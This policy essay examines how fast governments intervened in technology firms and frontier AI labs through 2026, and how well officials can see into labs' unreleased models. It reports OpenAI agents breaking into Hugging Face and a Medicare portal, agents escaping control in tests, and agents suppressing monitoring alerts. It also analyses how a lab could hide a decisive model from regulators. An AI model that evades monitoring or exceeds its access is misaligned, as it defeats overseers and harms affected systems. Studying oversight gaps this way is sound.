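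| Cryptography | Peace | Diffie and Hellman's article, November 1976 | Secrecy orders, April 1978 | 17 months | Inventors protested | Orders withdrawn in 1978; export rules relaxed in 2000 |
| British Steel | Peace | Closure plan, March 27, 2025 | Control under a new law, April 12 | 16 days | Kept ownership, lost control | Still in place at the end of 2025 |
| Nexperia | Peace | American warning, June 2025 | Veto under a 1952 law, September 30 | About 3½ months | Chinese factories broke with head office | Order suspended November 19, 2025 |
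| Intel | Peace | Demand that the chief executive resign, August 7, 2025 | Purchase of shares, August 22 | 15 days | Agreed | Passive stake from the start |

Governments acted in ten of these cases, and in seven they acted within a month. The median response time was about 20 days. The shortest lead Greenblatt gives a lone lab is two months, so a government that moved at the median speed would have plenty of time to act.

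Governments would look much slower if their responses were timed from an earlier starting point. Burleson asked for control of the telephones more than four and a half years before he got it, and Wilson seized the railroads almost nine months after the country entered the war. The quick actions followed obvious events, such as a declaration of war, a strike with a fixed date or a furnace about to go cold. The two slowest cases started with a letter and a journal article that only a few specialists understood. The government would start in a similar position if a lab hid its best model, but a lab's announcement that it was nine months ahead would give officials a clearer warning, much closer to a strike notice.

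During the war, in 1917 and 1918, the US government took over whole industries, and it took control of radio and the railroads under laws that Congress had already passed. In peacetime, officials have usually dealt with one company at a time. With General Electric, British Steel, Nexperia and Intel, they were also worried about a foreign buyer, a foreign owner or an executive's foreign investments. An American lab with mostly American shareholders wouldn't raise the same concern about foreign ties, though the discovery of Chinese spies inside it might.

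A government's reasons for taking control matter to a lab that wants to pause. Wilson took over the railroads to move more freight, Truman seized the steel mills to keep them producing, and the British government acted to keep blast furnaces running. Officials acted mainly to restrict a technology only in the cryptography case and in parts of the atomic one. Based on these cases, a government that took over a lab during a confrontation with China would be more likely to demand faster work than to protect a pause.

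### Plants are easier to control than knowledge

When the US government took control of the railroads in 1917, the railroads couldn't leave the country, and their managers had little reason to quit, since the government kept paying the owners. Atomic energy was also easier to control than it might seem, because a bomb needs fissionable material, which only huge, expensive plants could make. Controlling what people knew was harder. Howard Morland, a journalist with no security clearance, worked out the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government sued in 1979 to stop a magazine from publishing his article, then dropped the case. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, in Physics Today, uses the case to examine how secret the design had ever been.

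Cryptography did not require an industrial plant. Anyone who understood the mathematics could write an encryption program on an ordinary computer, and users abroad could copy it for free.

A frontier lab has some assets that are easy to move and others that are not. Its data centers, like steel mills, can't be moved, and only a few companies can supply the chips. Its model weights fit on a few hard drives, but a thief would still need a lot of chips to run thousands of copies. The lab's researchers could leave, as Diffie and Hellman could have taken their ideas to another university, but they couldn't take a data center with them. So a host government that acted while the lab still needed its data centers could probably stop the lab from moving abroad, even if some of its methods got out. The government would have less control as models became cheaper to train and run.

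### What the record leaves out

Eleven cases, most of them famous because a government intervened, are not enough to calculate how often governments take over private technology. A fair estimate would also have to count integrated circuits, commercial satellites, genetic engineering and the early internet companies, all of which mattered to national security. The US government funded, bought or regulated them but left their developers in private hands. Outright takeover of a new technology seems to have been rare in peacetime. Government takeovers were much more common during the Second World War, when Roosevelt seized dozens of plants, mostly over labor disputes.

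None of the companies in these cases could have overpowered the state. Truman feared a steelworkers' strike, but the steel companies posed no military threat to the government. A government facing a lab near a decisive advantage would have a stronger reason to act than Truman did, and might face a stronger opponent.

Atomic energy is the only case in the table with comparable stakes, and it led to the strictest peacetime control. But the government had funded and owned the bomb from the start, so the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took very little away from anyone. No American president has had to take a comparably powerful weapon from a company that built it before the government did.

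## What the United States government did to frontier labs in 2026

In 2026 the US government shut Anthropic out of defense contracts, issued an order that led Anthropic to take its newest models off the market for 18 days, and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a release. Neither company was close to a decisive strategic advantage. In November, Amodei said that the leading American labs usually stay within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Officials still had most of the power in every dispute, and the labs had ordinary commercial reasons to give way.

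### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2024, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks. In July 2025, it was one of four American AI companies to sign Defense Department contracts worth up to $200 million each. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service analysis by Harris and Cho, reports that the military and intelligence agencies used Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

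MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute* says the dispute began in late December 2025. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic asked to exclude fully autonomous weapons, which it thought current models were too unreliable to run, and mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered a violation of their rights.

In late February the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which might have let it demand Claude without those limits. On February 26, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) stressed how much Anthropic already did for national security. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, giving those that depended on it six months to do so. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or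 partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have cut the company off from any cloud provider or chip supplier that also worked for the military.

On March 3, Hegseth signed a formal determination that Claude was a significant supply chain risk. His department then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defense work (*D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, The National Law Review). By May 1, the Pentagon had reached agreements with xAI, Google and six other technology companies to use their AI on classified systems.

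Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon contract. In mid-February its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, so the contract was worth at most 1.4% of annual revenue. By May its annualized revenue had passed $47 billion. Some defense contractors stopped using Claude, but the day after the ban it became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. In November the company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. A lab with its own plan for advanced AI would have had more money and fewer demands on its time after these events.

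### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, because challenges to one of the two designations must go directly to a federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the other designation and Trump's directive on March 26, and the government's purchasing agency put Anthropic back on its lists. On August 27 she permanently struck down the designation and Hegseth's order to contractors. The designation relied on 10 U.S.C. 3252, which concerns sabotage by an adversary, and Lin found that the statute didn't cover a company openly enforcing its contract. She also held that the department had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights.

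In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit first declined to suspend Anthropic's designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713, then upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas, which left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. Section 4713 covers "any person" who might manipulate a product so as to disrupt it, and Katsas held that manipulation requires no bad motive.

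The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government's version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court's majority thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been worried about foreign saboteurs, and objected that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, welcomed the ruling and wrote that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

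A lab that hopes to end the period of AI danger needs a model that reliably refuses what its makers want it to refuse. Under the majority's reasoning, the power to train in such refusals can itself make the lab a security risk. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that officials could now use the law against other American companies whose restrictions hinder the military.

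The penalty remains modest, though. The department may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but after the California ruling it can't forbid those contractors to use Claude elsewhere. Anthropic didn't have to retrain anything and kept both of its limits. By mid-November it had challenged the September ruling.

In Washington, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did 149 former judges and a former defense secretary. OpenAI itself signed a deal with the Pentagon, and some of its users uninstalled ChatGPT in protest. Staff at rival labs may sympathize with a lab that resists the government, but their employers still took the business in this case.

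The episode is hard to place on the ladder of intervention. The Pentagon wanted operational integration on its own terms and ended with less access than it had before. Yet the NSA, part of the same department, reportedly later used Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese networks. Anthropic first gave outside partners access to Mythos in April, a month after Hegseth declared its products a risk, so one part of the military evidently treated the lab as a supplier it couldn't replace even after another had treated it as a threat.

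### Holding back new models

Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to about 50 partners, through a program called Project Glasswing, because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability and a framework for giving the government early access to those that score high enough. According to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), the NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Developers may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The order expressly did not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement"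 for new models.

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and a sister model, Mythos 5, to a small group of companies that defend networks and infrastructure. The next day Amodei published an essay proposing mandatory third-party testing of new models. If the tests showed unacceptable risks, he wrote, "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" (quoted in Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*). Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

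On June 12, two days after the essay, the Commerce Department told his company, Anthropic, to keep its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". In response, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, presumably because it couldn't check each user's nationality.

Officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards and wanted Anthropic to close it. *AI 173*, a commentary published on the forum LessWrong a week into the shutdown, called the demand impossible to meet, because a model that can repair insecure software must understand what is wrong with it, and an attacker could use the same knowledge. Amodei had asked for a power tied to published tests, but the order was not tied to any. The department lifted the restriction on June 30, and Anthropic put both models back into service.

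Before the 18 days were up, OpenAI showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6, and they asked it to release the model first to a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed and shared the list of partners with the government. When the limited version came out on June 26, Sam Altman called the restriction "bad news", because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everybody that day. The administration approved a broad launch twelve days later, on July 8, having issued no order at any point.

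Officials met executives from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies on August 4 to present the finished framework. It exempted models whose weights anybody can download, but the administration was considering including them, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the framework and the administration didn't plan to publish it. Much of the industry, including smaller labs, therefore didn't know which models it covered, where the thresholds were, or which "trusted partners" would get the strongest models early.

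### Licensing or a light touch?

The law firm Latham & Watkins called the June order "light-touch" in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, disagrees. He argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary "in name only".

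Much of the disagreement arises because the sources were written at different times. Latham & Watkins described the order's text on June 3, before the Commerce Department issued its own order on June 12. Conner wrote in August about what officials had done since. He argues that the June 12 order implicitly threatened every other developer, and that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 after seeing what happened to Anthropic. He finds the same pattern in February, when OpenAI signed its contract for classified work the day after the government punished Anthropic.

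Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar. But he objects that the president can now decide in secret who gets a powerful model and when. A president could, for example, give his own party's campaign early access, or delay one company's model while a competitor in which his family had invested went ahead. Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure and court review.

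For the few labs with the strongest models, "licensing" looks like a fair description of the summer of 2026, though it rested more on the companies' fear of the next order than on any statute. A company that needs a license can't release its product until the government agrees. Anthropic released Fable 5 without such permission, and officials acted three days later. GPT-5.6 is better evidence for Conner's view, since OpenAI changed its launch before anyone ordered it to and then waited for approval. But both cases fall within 26 days in June and July, and outsiders can't tell how often officials have asked for similar delays since, because the framework was still unpublished when Conner (2026) returned to the subject in *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October.

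On the ladder, the order and the framework gave the government visibility, while the restriction on Fable 5 and the delay of GPT-5.6 reached conditional permission. These measures all concerned models that a lab wanted to sell. A lab that kept its best system for its own research would never need the government's approval for a launch. Even the June 12 order barred only foreigners, so it wouldn't have stopped a lab's American staff from privately automating its research.

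### The accord, the task force and the shares

Anthropic had long supported more regulation. OpenAI had resisted it until September, when its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called voluntary commitments inadequate and asked Congress for binding federal safety requirements, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. He wrote this in the weeks after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and after reports of similar failures at Anthropic and elsewhere.

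Trump chose a voluntary agreement over a law. On September 29, he and six technology chiefs signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement by top firms to police themselves. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce these promises. Anthropic had already gone further by promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the accord as a step in the same direction.

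Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported. Choosing an intelligence official over someone from the Commerce Department or the science office supports Aschenbrenner's prediction that officials would come to see superintelligence as a security problem. Clayton's task force might become the standing group that Bostrom thinks a government needs before a fast takeoff. Neither the task force nor the accord moved the government above the lowest rung.

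Public ownership made even less progress, and the proposals would have very different effects. If the 5% stake that OpenAI considered giving away came on the same passive terms as the government's Intel stake, it would not let officials see inside the lab or veto its decisions. Senator Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company, which could amount to the takeover at the top of the ladder.

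Buying that much would need new money from Congress, because the sums available under the Defense Production Act are far too small. A gift of shares avoids this problem, and it might appeal to a company that wanted good relations with the White House.

Even a small stake would give officials a financial interest in the lab's growth, which could make them less patient with a pause. This effect may be weaker than it sounds, since a pause does not necessarily lower a lab's share price. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a delay in training its next model, though part of that rise was a recovery from a fall the week before.

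Trump also showed in November that he could change who runs a technology company without owning it. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, during a scandal over a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. The board announced on November 17 that it didn't intend to bring him back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors, and Huang had his job back by November 23, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia makes chips and isn't a frontier lab, but a president could press a lab's directors in the same way. He might need only a week to get a more cooperative chief executive appointed, or to keep one the board distrusted.

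### Anthropic asks for a brake

In a new essay on November 30, Amodei asked for much more than he had in June. He proposed that Congress require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside the labs. He also wanted limits on the speed of AI development, including a government power to block "the training or deployment" of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using its latest model to train the next one, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. The wait is meant to stop AI systems from improving themselves faster than people can follow.

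OpenAI published its own essay hours later, and the press treated the two as a joint appeal. But only Anthropic asked that day for a legal brake on training. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It did not propose giving governments the power to stop anyone.

Such a law would close the gap that the June order left open. Under Amodei's proposal, the government could stop a lab from training a model that no customer would ever use, and the waiting period would apply even to work done entirely in private. A lab that planned to hand its research over to AI would have to slow down at that point. If every American lab had to wait 90 days between generations, three generations would add about nine months. American labs would keep their places relative to each other,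 but the delay would be about as long as their lead over China, which Amodei says is usually six to twelve months. He would protect that lead with tighter export controls on chips.

The same law could help a careful lab by slowing its less careful American competitors too, so that the lab would no longer have to outrace or sabotage them. But officials would decide when the delay ended, so this would no longer be a lab-led exit.

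Anthropic also made a voluntary concession by postponing the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and promising to wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

Some of Dario Amodei's critics suspect that Anthropic wants strict rules to protect its position, an accusation Axios predicted in June. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the proposals but worries that they are too weak. He argues that a determined company could easily game risk reports, and that the labs' promise of employee-like access has fallen short in practice because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect.

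Congress will be friendlier to both Anthropic and its critics in January. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, though her Republican co-author hasn't yet accepted the changes. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. But Trump can veto any bill, and the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities they would need to override him on their own.

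Meanwhile the labs are speeding up. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that Anthropic had invited to inspect its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. It attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. In late November there was speculation that models at the top labs had made mathematical discoveries that could weaken some kinds of encryption. If that proves true, the NSA will have a much stronger reason to step in than it had over Fable 5.

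### How quickly Washington acted

Each interval in the table starts from the event that seems to have prompted the government to act. Choosing that event required judgment, especially for the accord, which had several causes.

| Episode | Trigger | Government action | Interval | Rung reached | Lab's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract | Dispute over limits, late December 2025 | Ban and designation, February 27 | About 2 months | Sought operational integration; ended in exclusion | Anthropic kept its limits and sued |
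| Executive Order 14409 | Mythos Preview, April | Order signed, June 2 | Under 9 weeks | Visibility, if the lab agrees | Companies at the August meeting agreed |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Release, June 9 | Ban on foreign access, June 12 | 3 days | Conditional permission | Anthropic switched both off for everyone |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's preview of its plans, June | Request for a limited launch | Before the launch | Conditional permission | OpenAI agreed and waited 12 days |
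| Testing framework | Order signed, June 2 | Presented to the labs, August 4 | 63 days | Visibility | Agreed; terms unpublished |
| White House accord | Hugging Face breach, July | Signed September 29 | About 11 weeks | Visibility, by promise | Six companies signed |
| Power to block training | Anthropic's request, November 30 | None by early December | Still open | None; would be conditional permission | Anthropic delayed its own training |

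Officials acted fastest when they could use an existing power against one company. In June, the Commerce Department did this in three days with a letter. Officials took weeks or months when they had to design something new or get several agencies or companies to agree. Greenblatt estimates a lone lab's lead at two to nine months, so a letter like the one in June could arrive near the start of even a two-month lead, while a new framework might arrive at the end of it.

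The courts were slower than the officials. Anthropic got its first relief 27 days after the ban, and the D.C. Circuit ruled 200 days after the company sued. A 200-day wait would use up almost three-quarters of a lab's nine-month lead, even if the lab won.

Each of these response times is counted from an event the government could see. Anthropic announced Mythos itself, released Fable 5 to the public and argued directly with the Pentagon. The figures therefore measure how fast officials respond once they know about a development, not how long they would take to discover a model that a lab had kept secret.

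Anthropic obeyed the June order at once, and no lab openly defied the government all year. But Anthropic and OpenAI both had commercial reasons to obey. Anthropic had filed for its stock offering on June 1, eleven days before the order, and few investors would have bought shares in a company defying federal export law. OpenAI wanted customers for GPT-5.6 and had a Pentagon contract to protect. A lab close to a decisive advantage would care much less about selling shares or keeping a contract, so it would be harder to predict whether it would obey.

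## What governments can see inside a lab

The US government restricted Fable 5 three days after Anthropic released it. A lab that planned to end the period of AI danger on its own might never release its best model, so officials would have to learn about the model some other way.

### How long models stay private

Mythos Preview has the clearest dates for how long staff used a model before it was announced. They began using an early version on February 24, 2026, according to its system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. Before giving it to staff widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that it wouldn't damage the company's systems, which it had not done for any earlier model. By the time Anthropic announced the model in April, staff had been able to use it for at least six weeks, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal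 AI Model Use*. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports that this period is usually months for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

Officials may have known about Mythos before the public did, because Anthropic gave it to government organizations for testing, but the company doesn't say when. Anthropic's most recent public risk report did not cover Mythos. The strongest model it covered was the older Opus 4.6.

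OpenAI has chosen when to tell the public about risks from its internal models, in one case after a problem had occurred and in another beforehand. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model that had behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. By the time outsiders read about this in July, the company had already paused internal access, added safeguards and restored limited access. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* warned that Astra, an unreleased model, might cross OpenAI's most serious threshold for hacking ability.

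The same delay also hides more progress as research speeds up. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as a year ago, as METR estimated, a six-week delay now hides about as much progress as a twelve-week delay did then.

### Testing before release

Government testers get little time with new models. miclchen used an AI model to collect the published figures for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* and spot-checked the results. Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days with Opus 4.6, and its American counterpart had about a week. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such tests.

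More time would help testers judge a release, but they would still miss most internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that testing before release can't catch a model that misbehaves during training or while the lab's own staff are using it.

The American center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Its officials now report informally to the White House. Critics fear that politics will alter or suppress the center's findings, but informal reporting could also get an alarming result to the president faster.

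Britain has more money for testing but less leverage over American companies. Kelly (2026) relayed reports in September that the British institute would not get access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The classified tests under Executive Order 14409 measure hacking, so a model that was superb at AI research but ordinary at hacking might fall below the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert would catch a mistake. The government gets access for the 30 days before trusted partners first receive the model. On that timetable, Anthropic's staff would have used Mythos for at least 12 days before officials saw it. If a lab had no outside partners, the 30-day period would never begin.

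### Duties to report internal use

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both cover internal use. They require developers to send the state a confidential summary of the risks every quarter. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found that the laws leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined, don't require the underlying test data, and give neither state an independent way to check what a company writes. The laws also don't define which changes to a model require an update between quarters.

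A lab could therefore file an accurate summary, hand most of its research over to AI the following week, and perhaps not have to report the change to the state for almost three months. That delay is longer than the shortest lead Greenblatt gives a lone company. Even a timely summary would go to state officials, who would have to recognize its importance and pass it to Washington.

European rules appear to cover AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exception for those built only for scientific research. But developers must give regulators a detailed report only when they put a model on the market. For internal systems, regulators mostly get the company's general safety framework.

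Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, federal officials could demand code, data and even model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. An information order under the Defense Production Act would have the same problem. Kwon and Casper call this circular, because regulators need information they could get only by already regulating. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, government inspectors work inside the plants and see monitoring data as it comes in.

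### What the incidents of 2026 exposed

Accidents sometimes expose models that a lab hasn't announced. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, one of the two models involved was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), citing the state's complaint, reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI took about a week to trace the attack to its own agents, and announced it on July 21.

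An incident in Australia took much longer to reach the government. In June, an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on September 10, at least ten weeks after the breach. Reporting deadlines like California's 15 days and New York's 72 hours would have shortened only the wait after OpenAI learned of the breach, because both start when the company discovers the incident.

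California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. He served a subpoena on September 30 and sued 47 days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI had answered the subpoena with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has been transparent and will keep working with his office. If the complaint is accurate, a state with subpoena power and a known incident to investigate couldn't get a full picture in that time, and an official with only a suspicion would probably do worse.

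OpenAI didn't plan these incidents, so the delays reflect weak monitoring as well as slow disclosure. A lab hiding a model on purpose would know about it from the start but could still lose track of what the model was doing. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts. An official who relied on the company's logs could miss what its managers missed.

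Federal agencies responded on October 16 with ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents, aimed particularly at powerful systems that aren't public. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says the agencies ask labs to report incidents and near misses to CAISSI and an NSA center. This gives the government a way to learn about incidents involving models that testing before release can miss, but a lab that wants to hide an incident can decline to report it.

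### People who see the lab's work

Independent evaluators have started to see more of what happens inside labs. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models. Apollo will study some unreleased models, and METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. But OpenAI decides what each assessment needs, and the evaluators have no announced duty to alert the government. If a lab suddenly ended such an arrangement, it would be a warning sign.

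The government also has direct contact with labs. Anthropic's engineers have reportedly worked inside the NSA, where they may learn what officials want and tell them about upcoming models. According to the Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly believe the government expects early access to advanced models and continuous consultation around major launches. These conversations could accidentally reveal a secret model, but they mostly concern models the lab intends to supply.

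Cloud providers know how much computing a lab rents and may learn about misuse, as Amazon did with Fable 5. But Fable 5 was already public, and providers don't ordinarily learn what a customer's researchers have discovered. A lab that owned its data centers would avoid this scrutiny.

Employees know far more than landlords do. California's law protects some employees who report dangers, but Kwon and Casper found no such protection in New York's law. Staff also talk to journalists, as they did in November when they told Axios about their companies' strongest internal models.

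Outsiders can find large data centers from satellite images, building permits and electricity contracts. These show roughly how many chips a lab has but not what it uses them for. A lab that moved half its chips from serving customers to secret research would use about as much power as before. Customers might notice slower service or tighter limits, though they would probably blame a shortage of chips.

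| Channel | What it can show about an unreleased model | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing before release | Its abilities, usually days before launch | The lab may never plan a launch |
| Classified NSA tests | Its hacking ability, up to 30 days before partners get it | Voluntary; not a test of AI research |
| California and New York summaries | The lab's own account of risks from internal use | Quarterly; no independent check |
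| EU reporting | The lab's general safety plan, and serious incidents | Detailed reports only for models on the market |
| Incident investigations | That the model exists, and some of what it did | Start only after something goes wrong |
| Evaluators inside the lab | Its behavior, its safeguards and parts of its training | The lab controls access |
| Engineers working with agencies | Hints about what is coming | Work mostly on models the agency already uses |
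| Cloud providers | Computing use and known misuse | Can't ordinarily see research results |
| Whistleblowers and leaks | Potentially everything, including the lab's plans | Unpredictable and hard to verify |
| Chips and power | The scale of the lab's computing | Looks the same whatever the chips are doing |

### Proposals for earlier warning

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recommends that companies disclose what their internal models can do, how they use them, what safeguards are in place, and who is responsible for decisions. Disclosures about use might give the earliest warning that a lab is pulling far ahead. A company that hands its research to AI has to change how its staff work and how it divides its chips, probably well before anyone can show that the model would matter in a war.

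Maheshwari and colleagues propose one reporting format that would satisfy the California, New York and EU rules. A company would write a report whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to write one about Mythos in February. This would close the gap between quarterly summaries, but the company would still decide whether a model was different enough to require a report.

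*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that a company tell the government about its internal systems in exchange for access to energy and better security. A lab worried about Chinese spies might accept, but it would give up its secrecy before its lead was large enough to protect it.

None of these proposals would reliably catch a company that was willing to lie. To catch one, officials would need inspectors with the right to enter the lab, see how it was using its chips and talk to staff in private.

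### Could a lab keep the secret anyway?

The best reason to think a lab could keep a large advance secret is that it would have little to hide physically. The Manhattan Project needed enormous plants, but a lab could make the advance in software, on computers it already owned. Only a few managers and researchers would need to know how good the result was. If AI did most of the work, the lab wouldn't have to hire many more people.

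An internal model speeds up research mainly if researchers use it, which is one reason Anthropic gave its staff wide access to Mythos. A lab that restricted its best model to one small team would give up much of this benefit until AI could replace the other researchers.

Suppose that everyone who knows about a secret model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of telling an outsider each month. If 1,000 people know, the secret has about a 14% chance of lasting two months and almost no chance of lasting nine. If only 30 know, the chances are about 94% for two months and 76% for nine. The leak rate is invented, and people don't decide independently, since one resignation can encourage others to talk and a shared belief in the mission can keep a whole team quiet. But the chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know, and that number would fall as AI took over more of the research, so secrecy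 may become easier just as the model becomes more dangerous.

Investors and suppliers would make it harder for a lab to hide an advanced model. Anthropic has been a listed company since November 2026, so its shareholders would ask why it was spending so much on computing without releasing better products. Chip suppliers and cloud companies would have similar questions. A company could cite a difficult training run or extra safety work, which would be plausible for a few months.

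Even if news of a breakthrough leaked, officials would still have to find out whether it was true, because such rumors are common in the AI industry. This might take days if evaluators were already inside the lab, but otherwise it could take weeks of letters and legal argument, as California's investigation suggests. A small team could plausibly hide a decisive model from Washington for two months, but nine months looks unlikely unless AI had already replaced most of the staff.

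Foreign intelligence services might not have to wait for a leak if Chinese spies have penetrated American labs as deeply as *America's Superintelligence Project* claims.

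## How China's party-state controls its AI companies

The Chinese government has many more ways than Washington to watch and pressure companies, so a lab in Beijing or Hangzhou would find it harder to keep a secret. An article in The Cairo Review says it is partly true but mostly misleading to assume, as people in Washington commonly do, that Beijing could nationalize its AI labs overnight. If it could, no Chinese lab could carry out an exit privately. But most Chinese controls apply to what a company sells, who owns it and what crosses the border, and a lab-led exit could begin with a model that the lab never releases.

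### The party and the state inside the company

The Communist Party's constitution requires a party organization in any workplace with at least three party members, and Chinese company law requires firms to let it operate. Most big technology companies have a party committee. In a state-owned enterprise, the committee discusses major decisions before the board makes them. In a private firm, it usually has no formal vote and spends much of its time on study sessions and contact with local officials. But its members answer to superiors outside the company, which would make it harder for a lab to hide its work from the party.

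The team of 30 imagined earlier had about a 76% chance of keeping its secret for nine months. If two members each have a one-in-ten chance every month of telling their party superiors, that falls to about 12%, though the chance of keeping the secret for two months is still about 62%. The leak rates behind these figures are invented. A careful lab could try to keep active party members off the team, but those members might notice they were being excluded.

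State funds also buy golden shares in private companies. Typically, a fund linked to a regulator buys 1% of a company's main Chinese subsidiary and gets a board seat. In April 2021, a state-backed buyer bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors.

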